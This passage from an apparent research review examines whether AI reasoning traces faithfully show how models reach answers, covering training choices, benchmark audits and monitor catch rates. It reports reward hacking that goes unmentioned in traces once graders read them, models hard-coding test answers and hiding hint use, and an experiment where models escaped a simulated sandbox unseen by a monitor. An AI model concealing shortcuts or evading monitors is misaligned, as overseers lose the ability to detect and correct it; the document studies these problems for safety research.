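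Perplexity has also been falling much faster. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This fits the timing of the jump in unwritten reasoning, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the newer models also differ in size, data and design. The exact rate is uncertain because the fit uses so few models.

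draganover collects more evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without a trace, and wants all frontier companies to publish the relationship, as OpenAI has. Until they do, the finding rests largely on one company's models.

The effect on controllability is easier to connect to reinforcement learning, but its direction has changed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models could barely control their traces and that more reinforcement learning made them worse at it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI saw the opposite. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about the trace in 60.9% of cases, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's December study also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Neither result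 shows how often models control their traces without being asked.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces less monitorable overall than those of earlier models. It attributes the drop to the model's greater capability, not to its architecture or to any training aimed directly at the traces, but outsiders can't check this explanation. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that, within days of the release, researchers were remarking that the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

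### How much can outcome rewards explain?

An outcome reward never penalizes a model for leaving out steps, but the model can safely leave out only the steps it can do internally. Pretraining largely determines which steps those are, so the same reward could produce more idle text in a stronger model than in a weaker one.

Comparing GPT-6 Astra's traces with those of an older model can't separate these causes. It is fairer to compare copies of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, as Dhoot did with OLMo-3. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the largest scale of the time, and that longer traces were generally more monitorable. GPT-6 Astra came later, so these findings don't establish what happened in its training.

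Outcome rewards may still contribute to unwritten reasoning. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer puzzles directly, and the models improved, so this training can teach a model to solve a particular kind of task without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's summary lists pretraining and architecture as causes of better unwritten reasoning, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning has no effect.

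### Benchmark items that no longer force written steps

Whether a question requires written steps depends on the model as well as the question. In Boppana and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1's answers to the hardest GPQA questions improved along with its written reasoning, which suggested that the model needed to write. GPT-6 Astra gets 89% of GPQA right without writing anything. Newer models may therefore be able to solve a benchmark without a written trace even if its designers found in 2025 that models could not.

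Anyone relying on this property has to retest it for each model by asking many times for an immediate answer. If a model solves an item with a trace but fails all 20 attempts without one, its success rate without a trace is probably below 14%. The item then most likely requires written working, or at least the extra computation that a trace allows. Replacing the trace with filler text can help show which.

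A model's failure to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is weaker evidence about its ability than a success, because the result depends on the prompt. OpenAI doesn't offer a setting that turns off GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and getting immediate answers for the time-horizon estimate took a special instruction and the lowest reasoning setting. A different prompt might have produced better results.

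Making problems harder for people won't reliably force models to write out their reasoning again. In a single pass, a model may now solve a problem that takes a contest student half an hour but not a small KenKen grid. Problems with long chains of exact, dependent steps should work better, but the chains would have to be longer than ten steps, since GPT-6 Astra already follows ten lookups in a row without a mistake.

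A model that answers correctly without a trace may have done the full calculation inside the network, working out the 15 groups and multiplying by 2½, or it may have memorized the answer from its training data. A tester could distinguish the two by changing the numbers in the recipe, asking for the new answer without a trace, and checking whether the model still gets it right.

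## Which training choices improve or damage traces?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from letting a grader read the trace during training. In a small experiment at Google, this more than tripled the share of exploits that the trace didn't mention. Length penalties may do similar damage, but the evidence is mixed. Most attempts to improve traces raised the score they targeted, and some also raised a separate measure by a few points, but one had no measurable effect.

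A training run can combine any of these pressures with a reward for correct answers, so if a model's traces get worse during reinforcement learning, the outcome reward isn't necessarily the cause.

### Graders that read the trace

A program can check a number or run a test, but many tasks need a language model as the grader. If that grader sees the whole transcript, the wording of the trace can affect the reward.

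Suppose the answer to the cupcake item leaks into the prompt and all 16 outputs answer 37.5. Eight of them copy the leaked answer, and four of those eight disclose this in their traces. If the grader scores only the answers, every output gets 1, so every advantage is zero and nothing changes. A grader that also scores the traces might give 0 to the four outputs that disclose copying and 1 to the rest. Those four then get an advantage of −1.7 and the other twelve get +0.6. The four outputs that copy without disclosing it get the same positive advantage as the eight that do the arithmetic, so training discourages disclosure but not copying.

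Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, section 3.4.5.2, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. During training, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

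If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone reading the traces would still have found most of the hacks, but would have seen the number fall slightly while hacking was increasing.

When Google hid the thoughts from the grader in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that letting the grader see the trace, not rewarding results, caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The runs were small, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

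### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI has reported that, in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, it accidentally let the language models that scored outputs see the traces too. It found the mistake after building a system to detect such cases and scanning its past runs. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examines OpenAI's account and notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed traces in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

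OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did no substantial damage, because seeing the trace made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small for these tests to detect. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different prompts. If those two disagree on 3% of outputs, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changes 1% of scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved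 ten trillion tokens, so the affected part could be

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

The monitorability score could also miss a rare but important change. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected outputs, or about 15 in every million training outputs, and the grader penalized only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed such remarks.

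OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change traces. All but one used more graded samples than any of the released models had, and Redwood finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI measured. Grading may affect rare remarks differently. In benchmark traces, an example would be "I think I've heard of this problem before", which Tang and colleagues' model wrote. A grader that penalized such remarks could remove them without much effect on the results of a hint test.

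Redwood suspects that 1.5% of the outputs matter less than other influences. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on text from older ones, which could pass on habits of concealment. Rewards for presentable answers can also affect the trace, a risk Korbak and colleagues raised too. A commenter on the review adds that fine-tuning on traces may teach a model to make its reasoning look nice, even if the model that wrote them had nothing to hide.

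Researchers are starting to measure training pressures separately. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a formal method for working out which pressures make a trait more common. Outsiders can't do this with only the finished model.

### Pressure for shorter traces

A developer who wants shorter traces can subtract a small amount of reward for each token. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens and λ is a small weight, then

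reward = C − λ × n

A tiny λ seems harmless, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all 16 outputs are correct, C is the same for each and λ cancels out:

A = (mean length − n) / (standard deviation of length)

Suppose eight correct outputs on the cupcake item use 60 tokens and the other eight use 80, because they add a sentence about the professor's hint. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 10, so the short outputs get +1 and the long ones −1. These are the same advantages that GRPO gives to right and wrong answers on a question where half the outputs are right. On questions that the model always gets right, the length penalty is the only signal, however small it is. (Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which weakens a very tiny penalty.)

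The same arithmetic could increase the training effect of a grader that the trace influences only slightly. Redwood's reviewer assumes that if an effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's usual variation, it has about one ten-thousandth of the influence on training. That follows for a simple algorithm with small updates, as the reviewer says, but not for GRPO on questions where all the outputs would otherwise get the same reward.

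A length penalty applies equally to padding and disclosure. Training keeps a sentence if it helps the model reach the right answer often enough to offset the penalty for its length. The steps in solving a hard problem would usually meet that condition, but an admission that the answer came from a hint would not.

The evidence so far doesn't show that training for shorter traces consistently harms them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reaches the same conclusion, and Xiong and colleagues got more monitorable traces from a model trained with a lower length limit. DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalized long traces, did start using shorthand, but the shorthand didn't save tokens. Much of a long trace comes after the model has settled on its answer, so a penalty can remove a lot of text before it removes anything a reader needs.

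### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Reward changes meant to improve traces are easy to misjudge, because a model can score higher on the new reward without its traces becoming more faithful. Yu and colleagues added two rewards that raised causal importance and sufficiency, but some of the resulting traces were still nonsense. Improvement on a test not used in training is better evidence that the traces have improved.

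*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for steps that rely on the right evidence. Each question comes with documents, and the model must combine facts from several of them to answer it. Suppose the cupcake question comes with the recipe, this year's guest list of 60 children and last year's list of 45. The answer needs only the recipe and this year's list, so a step that relies on last year's list counts as unfaithful, even if the model's final answer is 37.5.

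A verifier checks whether each step is supported, and training scales the advantage for that step's tokens accordingly. In an output with a positive advantage, supported steps get the full advantage and unsupported steps get a fraction α of it. In an output with a negative advantage, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get a fraction α of it. If α is 0.2, an unsupported step in a correct output with an advantage of +1.7 gets 0.34. In ordinary GRPO it would get the full 1.7, like the false equation in the earlier cupcake example.

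Gui and colleagues also changed the outcome reward so that a model can decline to answer. They first measure how often the untrained model is right (x₀) and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining (y₀). During training, a correct answer earns y₀, a wrong one costs x₀, and declining an answerable question earns 0. Declining counts as correct if the documents don't contain the answer. For a model that starts out right 60% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, a correct answer earns 0.3 and a wrong one loses 0.6. Answering then pays only if the model's chance p of being right satisfies

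0.3 × p > 0.6 × (1 − p), or p > ⅔

That threshold is also the model's initial accuracy on the questions it attempted. Rewarding only correct answers would encourage the model to guess every time.

Compared with earlier outcome-based methods, *FaithRL* lowered the rate of wrong answers by an average of 4.7 points and raised the rate of correct ones by 1.6 on three sets of multi-document questions. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points on two mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on familiar tasks but by only 6.5% on unfamiliar ones. Because training rewarded that share directly, the 6.5% figure is a better measure of how well the improvement generalized.

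These gains make a trace a better argument for its answer, but not necessarily a more truthful account of how the model reached that answer. The loan model's traces would probably pass this kind of check because the debts and incomes they cited were in the applications, even though they left out nationality, the deciding factor. The method also needs a known set of evidence for each question, which most benchmarks don't provide.

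### Rewarding traces that other models can follow

Sivakumaran and colleagues call their method REMUL. It cuts a trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each portion to three other models, the listeners, along with the question. The trace earns a point whenever a listener that continues from the cut reaches the original model's answer:

match reward = number of listener answers, out of 9, that equal the model's own

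If two of the three listeners get 37.5 from the first quarter of the cupcake trace, and all three get it from the longer portions, the reward is 8. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a trace that leads everyone to 24 would get the same reward as one that leads everyone to 37.5.

To recover accuracy, Sivakumaran and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, leaving the trace out of the training loss. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average results over four reasoning benchmarks. Among answers changed by a hint, disclosure is the share whose traces give the hint as the reason.

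| Training | Accuracy | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Match reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Match and correctness in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| REMUL (match reward, then fine-tuning on answers) | 53.0% | 68.4% |
| Reward for disclosing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% |

REMUL's training data contained no hints, so its 2.5-point gain in disclosure is evidence of a small but real change in how the model reports its reasoning. Rewarding disclosure itself raised the rate by 12.6 points but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Combining disclosure and accuracy in a single reward left the model worse on both than when it started, which the researchers attribute to conflicting signals.

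Some of the evidence for the gain in disclosure is weak. The smallest benchmark has only 120 questions, so its gain of 2.6 points amounts to three traces at most, though the gain was similar (2.8 points) on the largest, which has 3,259 logic puzzles. Every hint was a user's stated opinion, and a word list was used to determine whether a trace disclosed it. For this kind of hint, keyword methods have given traces far higher ratings than stricter judges have.

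A model could also earn this reward by stating its answer in the first line of the trace, since every listener would then reach the same conclusion. Listeners that see the question may also reach that answer without the trace. The models don't seem to have exploited these weaknesses much. When Sivakumaran and colleagues cut traces short and made the models answer, the trained models depended more on the rest of the trace than before, by up to 4.6 points on their measure. Independent ratings of legibility also improved.

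### Rewarding dependence on the trace

If the answer depends on the trace, a reader at least knows that the trace mattered. *Why2Speak* tested a reward for such dependence on Qwen3-8B, in a task where the model reads a group conversation and decides whether to intervene or stay silent:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here dep is 1 if the model decides differently after its full trace than after a shortened one, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 if it depends on the trace in this way and 1 if it doesn't.

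The bonus made no measurable difference. The untrained model scored 0.536 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two decisions. A model trained on correctness alone scored 0.520, and one trained with the bonus scored 0.549. Those gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the same reward. The test that compares the real trace with neutral filler also showed no gain in dependence on the trace.

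The researchers explain that the model can earn the bonus by depending on having a trace, whatever its content. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B intervened at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and cutting a trace short pushes the model toward that behavior. So when silence is correct, a meaningless trace could earn the bonus as easily as a thoughtful one, as long as the model stays silent after the full trace and speaks up after a shortened one. A reward that compared the trace with filler of the same length would fix this problem.

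The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the behavior that the bonus targeted didn't increase either. The model may have learned little from this training. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing about correctness when all its samples make the same decision, and this model was often confidently wrong.

Training did improve one score, the share of cases in which the reasons in the trace matched the kind of intervention the conversation called for. It was 37.8% before training, 42.5% after training on correctness and 47.4% with the bonus. But when the researchers read the model's activations before it began to reason, they found little sign that it already held the reasons it would give. The model gave the right reason more often, but that isn't evidence that the traces reported its actual reasons.

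Fine-tuning on the decision alone did more harm. It raised macro-F1 to 0.620 when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.367 when the model reasoned first. REMUL's fine-tuning on answers caused no comparable drop, perhaps because those answers came after a trace.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) changed how GRPO updates the model in four alternative ways, keeping the reward and the way the model generates outputs the same. They wanted the information that determines the answer to pass from the prompt into the trace and from there into the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer.

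- **Update mask.** While the algorithm computes an update, the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, so the model has to predict the answer from the trace.
- **Gradient mask.** The answer can still attend to the prompt, but the learning signal can't strengthen that connection.
- **Trace-only gradients.** Only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- **Adversarial perturbation.** The algorithm distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a way chosen to cause as much trouble as possible. The model has to learn to cope with the distortion, which should make the answer rely less on the prompt.

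To measure the result, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to each earlier token. If the sensitivities total 30 for the prompt, 60 for the trace and 10 for the answer's own tokens, the answer depends 30% on the prompt and 60% on the trace. Training should shift this dependence toward the trace.

The sensitivity measure was first checked on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four frontier models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The sensitivity measure ranked the two models in the same order as the judges. A simpler measure, which compares the answer with and without access to the trace, ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be right half the time.

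The training experiments used small models and three tasks. In the first, an arithmetic problem came with a professor's guess that was correct 75% of the time. In the second, the model had to repair faulty code and could cheat by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. The third was ordinary mathematics, with misleading hints added only after training. The interventions made the models rely more on their traces, and shortcuts and cheating became more visible there. In some settings, the models also followed wrong hints less often.

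The sensitivity scores are weak evidence of honesty, because the gradient mask blocks the route they measure. The models' mentions of their own cheating are stronger evidence, because nothing in the training rewarded them. The mathematics results matter most for benchmarks, because the models had never trained with hints and so couldn't have learned a habit of reporting them.

The method forces a shortcut to pass through the trace, but the model can still disguise it as reasoning. For example, it could write a calculation that fits a professor's hint, or a justification like the loan model's, and then answer from that text.

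Training on mutual information has a related weakness. The mutual information between a trace C and an answer A is

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

or how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model answers 24 half the time and 37.5 half the time, H(A) is 1 bit. Any trace that gives away the answer earns the full bit, whether or not it says why the model chose it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, report that Anwar and colleagues (2026) trained models both on this quantity and on how well a monitor agreed with a label. They point out that mutual information can also reward details that have nothing to do with what the monitor is looking for.

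### Training models to disclose hints

Fu and colleagues trained models to describe the influence of planted material. They first showed that the usual score can exaggerate gains from such training, because models would have given some of the hinted answers without the hint.

In the earlier example, the hint accounts for 80 of every 100 hinted answers and the monitor flags 60. The score assumes that all 60 flags fall on those 80, a detection rate of 75%. But if 20 of the flags fall on the other 20 answers, the monitor caught only 40 of the 80, or 50%. In general, with R as the share of hinted answers that the hint accounts for and T as the share flagged, the true detection rate lies between

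(T + R − 1) / R and T / R

with limits of 0 and 1. Xiong and colleagues' score uses the upper end. When the hint accounts for half of the hinted answers and the monitor flags half, as in the example with four samples, the upper end is 1 and the lower end is 0, so the apparently perfect score says nothing about detection.

Fu and colleagues then built pairs of tasks, with and without planted material. The additions were useful facts (such as a medical finding), suggested answers, pressure to underperform, and incentives to lie. They trained models on them in three ways:

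- **Supervised fine-tuning.** A copy of the model receives private instructions to explain how it used or rejected the planted material. The student then imitates the resulting traces without seeing the instructions.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Language models judge the trace and the answer separately, and their judgments set the reward.
- **On-policy distillation.** A teacher with the private instructions gives feedback on responses that the student wrote itself.

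All three generally improved scores at both ends of the range, across several monitors and twelve tasks from a separate benchmark. The size of the gain varied, in some cases depending on which end was used. After on-policy distillation, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic puzzles with suggested answers rose by 12.45 points at the upper end and fell by 6.22 at the lower end. Reporting only the upper end would have made this look like a clear success.

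In the reinforcement learning version, judges read the trace, as Google's grader did. This version rewards disclosure, whereas Google's training made disclosure rarer. The effect of grading a trace therefore depends on what the grader rewards, and a developer who grades traces to improve honesty relies on the judges to recognize an honest trace.

The student models also learned to discuss planted material even when they rejected it. The examples covered only influences that appear in the prompt, so, as with training on instruction following, the behavior may not extend to answers a model memorized during pretraining.

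## What can a trace from a newer model show about how an item was solved?

A trace can show that a newer model is able to write a valid solution, and it sometimes reveals a shortcut. By itself, it rarely shows that the written solution produced the answer. The absence of a visible shortcut is also weak evidence that the model didn't take one. The strength of that evidence varies by model and benchmark, and a reviewer can measure it.

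The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of test validity to machine learning, asks researchers to state what they want to infer from a score, list the conditions the inference depends on, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the conclusion accordingly. Broader claims need stronger conditions. On the cupcake item, repeated correct answers are enough to support "the model can answer this," but "the model can handle proportions" needs correct answers on recipes with other numbers. "The model got 37.5 by counting groups of four" is a claim about one run of the network, and the trace is usually the main evidence for it.

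### Which conclusions hold up

The plateau in faithfulness mainly weakens conclusions drawn from what a trace leaves out. If a model discloses only some of the hints it follows, a cupcake trace that never mentions a professor doesn't show that a professor's hint had no influence. Admissions are more reliable evidence. The statement "The file header gives 24, so I'll go with that" is a fairly strong sign of a shortcut, because a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to invent that explanation. The model could still be imitating its training data, so a reviewer should remove the header and ask again if possible.

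If an answer depends only weakly on the trace, there is less reason to think the written steps produced it. Where causal importance was near zero, Yu and colleagues concluded that the model had in effect decided before it began to write, and that the trace was an explanation after the fact or a by-product of training. The model may still have solved the item, and its written solution may still be valid. Traces with concrete steps, calculations and a varied vocabulary tended to score higher on both of the study's measures, but these features are only a rough clue. The loan model's traces were full of specific figures and still left out the deciding factor.

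A reader who can't follow a trace can't draw conclusions from reading it, including that it shows no sign of a shortcut. An auditor should count an unreadable trace as missing rather than as clean. Experiments that cut the trace or replace it with filler still work, because they don't require anyone to understand it. Newer closed models usually provide only a summary of the trace, which rules out these experiments too, because the auditor doesn't have the original text.

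A longer trace makes it harder to tell which method produced the answer, because the model often writes out some of its methods after it has settled on an answer. The order of events still helps, because a formula that first appears at token 2,000 can't have produced an answer the model would already have given at token 1,500.

When a model got a hard item right with little working, reviewers used to have good reason to suspect that it had memorized the answer. That is now weaker evidence of memorization, because GPT-6 Astra can solve some problems without writing out its reasoning, including some that take a skilled person 15 minutes or more. For the same reason, a full written solution is weaker evidence that the model needed to write one. Neither change applies to items that the model reliably fails without a trace.

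### Comparing two generations of models

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a new model takes fewer shortcuts on a benchmark than its predecessor, and both models actually use a shortcut on 20% of items. The reviewer has a third model flag traces that show signs of a shortcut. It wrongly flags 5% of traces from items solved without one. It catches 80% of the older model's shortcuts but only 40% of the newer model's, because the newer model mentions them less often.

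In 100 traces from the older model, the reader flags 16 of the 20 shortcuts and 4 of the 80 clean traces, 20 in total. In 100 traces from the newer model, it flags 8 shortcuts and 4 clean traces, 12 in total. The reviewer reports a fall from 20% to 12%, although both models took shortcuts equally often.

If p is the true share of items with a shortcut, then

flagged = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × 0.05

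and solving for p gives

p = (flagged − 0.05) / (catch rate − 0.05)

The corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 for the older model and 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.20 for the newer one. Epidemiologists correct disease rates from imperfect tests in the same way.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a shortcut | 20% | 20% |
| Shortcuts that the reader catches | 80% | 40% |
| Traces flagged | 20% | 12% |
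| Corrected estimate | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged traces that really contain a shortcut | 80% | 67% |
| Unflagged traces that hide a shortcut | 5% | 14% |

The last row matters most to someone judging a single item. Before reading the trace, the reviewer should put the chance of a shortcut at 20%. A clean-looking trace lowers that to 5% if it came from the older model, but only to 14% if it came from the newer one.

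If a third model took shortcuts just as often but disclosed them so openly that the reader caught 95%, the audit would flag 23% of its traces. Without the correction, the most candid model would also appear to take shortcuts most often.

The correction makes the estimates less precise. With 200 items per model, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 27% for the older model and 7% to 33% for the newer one. The catch rate is also uncertain. If the reviewer planted 50 shortcuts in the newer model's items and the reader caught 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected estimate between 14% and 33%. As the catch rate approaches the false alarm rate, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the audit becomes uninformative.

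A larger danger is measuring the catch rate on the wrong kind of shortcut. Suppose the reader catches 40% of planted hints but only 10% of memorized answers, and the real shortcuts are memorized answers. If 20% of traces relied on them, the reader would flag 6% of traces, and the formula with a catch rate of 40% would give an estimate of 3%. The rate at which models disclose using a professor's opinion therefore can't be used as the rate at which they disclose using contaminated training data.

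Newer models sometimes evade a monitor that caught earlier ones. In an AISI experiment that 凤凰网 describes, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts escaped without triggering an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused. It also counts only attempts that both escaped and went unnoticed, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor catches the model. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, so a catch rate from a test may not carry over to an ordinary benchmark run.

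### Checks to run for each model and benchmark

Results from one model or benchmark often don't carry over to another. DeepSeek-R1 settled on its answers early for general-knowledge questions but not for hard science ones, and training on science made one of Xiong and colleagues' models less monitorable on code. A reviewer using traces as evidence therefore needs to repeat the following checks for each combination of model and benchmark.

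- Record whether the traces are raw or summarized, along with the model version and the reasoning setting. If the developer has disclosed that a grader saw the traces during training, the reviewer should record that too.
- Ask for immediate answers with no reasoning, about 20 times per item, and confirm that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens. This shows whether the finished model needs a trace, which Yu and colleagues' separately trained baseline can't.
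- On the items that need a trace, cut it at about ten points and compare the results with filler of the same length. This requires an interface that lets the reviewer supply a partial trace, which in practice often means an open model.
- Measure sufficiency with a second model, and count a success only when it reaches the original model's answer both with and without the question. A low score is more informative than a high one.
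- Plant hints in the benchmark's own items, choosing hints that resemble its likely shortcuts. Xiong and colleagues excluded tests in which the hint changed fewer than 5% of answers. The reviewer should report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, because the correction needs both and g-mean² merges them.
- Grade legibility on a sample, with people checking some of the automated grades, and count traces below a fixed score as missing.

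When Xiong and colleagues compared versions of the same model from different points in training, monitorability scores on science, code and general knowledge rose and fell together. This suggests that a hint test in one of these areas gives some evidence about monitorability in the others. Mathematics was less closely linked, possibly because its questions were open-ended and used different hints.

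None of these checks shows whether the steps are correct. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid when its steps follow the rules of the subject and agree with each other and with the conclusion. They treat this as separate from faithfulness. They recommend testing validity mechanically where possible, such as by recomputing arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying tool calls. As a fallback, they accept a language model with a grading guide, but consider it weaker evidence.

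They also distinguish three ways of getting an item right. Memorization reproduces text the model has seen and usually fails when the wording changes slightly. Comprehension, in their sense, uses learned associations that survive rewording. Reasoning is a search in which the next step and the stopping point depend on what the model has found so far. A model that has trained on three school arithmetic problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it can probably solve the next one from learned associations. The trace could look the same in all three cases. Rewording an item helps to expose memorization, but to detect reliance on learned associations, a tester needs an item whose structure is new to the model.

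In an invented example, a model gets 150 of a benchmark's 200 items right. It can usually answer 90 of those correctly without a trace, which leaves 60 that need one. Cutting and filler tests show that the content of the trace matters on 42 of the 60, and the steps are valid on 36 of those. The reviewer can say that the model reached its answers through valid written steps on 36 items. On the 90, it may have reasoned well inside the network or remembered the answers, and the trace can't show which. Even on the 36, a hint might have steered the model toward the calculation it wrote, so the catch rate from the hint test still applies.

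### Published readings of benchmark solutions

Published accounts of how models solved benchmark items rely mostly on reading the traces and include few experiments. The most useful accounts make claims that reading a trace can support.

In early 2025, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, commented on OpenAI's results for o3-mini on FrontierMath, a private set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced two very different scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, while Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. Glazer had seen the extremely long traces from the high-scoring run and described an internal dialogue in which the model was fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking.

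These were raw traces, which most outsiders don't get. But the explanation for the higher score is a causal claim, which reading the traces can't establish. Most such reflections changed nothing in the open models that Kang and colleagues studied. Cutting o3-mini's traces just before and after each correction would have shown whether the corrections mattered. Other people also couldn't repeat the reading, because the problems are private. Glazer acknowledged that this made the results less legible to the public and planned to publish the problem writers' comments on the traces.

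Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes solutions in more detail. The developer, xAI, paid for the report, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. One problem, from the 2025 AIME competition, rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° around the origin and asks where the original and the rotated curve cross in the fourth quadrant. Grok 4 and other models applied the rotation formula, substituted, and solved

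3x⁴ + 2√3 x³ − 25x² − 6√3 x + 40 = 0

A person might notice that, for this curve, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3 x. The crossing point lies on that line, so

x² + √3 x − 4 = 0

which gives x ≈ 1.31. The quadratic is a factor of the longer equation, so both routes reach the same point. From this and similar problems, Epoch AI concludes that Grok 4 prefers long calculation to clever shortcuts.

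This is a sound description of what Grok 4 writes, but it doesn't show that the long equation produced the answer. A reviewer could test that by changing −25 to −24 in a partial solution and checking whether the final answer changes. Changing the 4 in the original problem to a 5 would test for memorization. For a benchmark reader, the conclusion about style matters less than whether the model could solve the problem by any method.

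The same report contains a good example of positive evidence. On a very hard problem from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, used Gabriel graphs, an established topic that probably no contestant knew. A model could hardly write about Gabriel graphs without having learned about them, so the text is strong evidence that the model used background knowledge. However, xAI had supplied its top-rated solutions, which may not resemble the model's usual work.

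Epoch AI also noticed that the public version of Grok 4 Heavy often searched the web and found write-ups of the test problems, so its report relies partly on other sources for that version. When MathArena, a site that grades models on competitions, tested the standard Grok 4 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), most of its answers gave a result with no explanation. A short prompt that xAI had used in training produced much longer answers that looked more like proofs. How much working a model shows can therefore depend on a sentence in the prompt, so a missing explanation is poor evidence that the model had no explanation to give.

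Traces are easier to interpret on proof problems because graders mark the written argument itself. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had experts grade models' full solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release, before any solutions could have entered training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored less than 5%. The paper also identified common kinds of failure in the traces. An invalid step in a submitted proof is invalid whatever the network did, so finding these errors doesn't require assuming that the trace is faithful, though explaining why the model made them would. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* examines proofs too, and compares how models and people solved the same problems.

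Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, reports a score of 29% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a record at the time. Epoch AI interprets the score as a better ability to solve problems that require deep background knowledge and precise calculation. This interpretation describes what the problems require, and it would be true however the model solved them.

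*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems with exact reference solutions, avoids much of the dependence on a reader's judgment. A program matches each response against the known intermediate results and recomputes the arithmetic. A language model judges only the intermediate results that the program couldn't match, and it sees the correct values, so it never has to solve the problem. This helps with a weakness that Roytburg and colleagues found in small judge models, which couldn't check science traces they didn't understand. The method can establish that a solution is valid, but not that the model used it to reach the answer, because a model could settle on an answer first and then write out every expected step.

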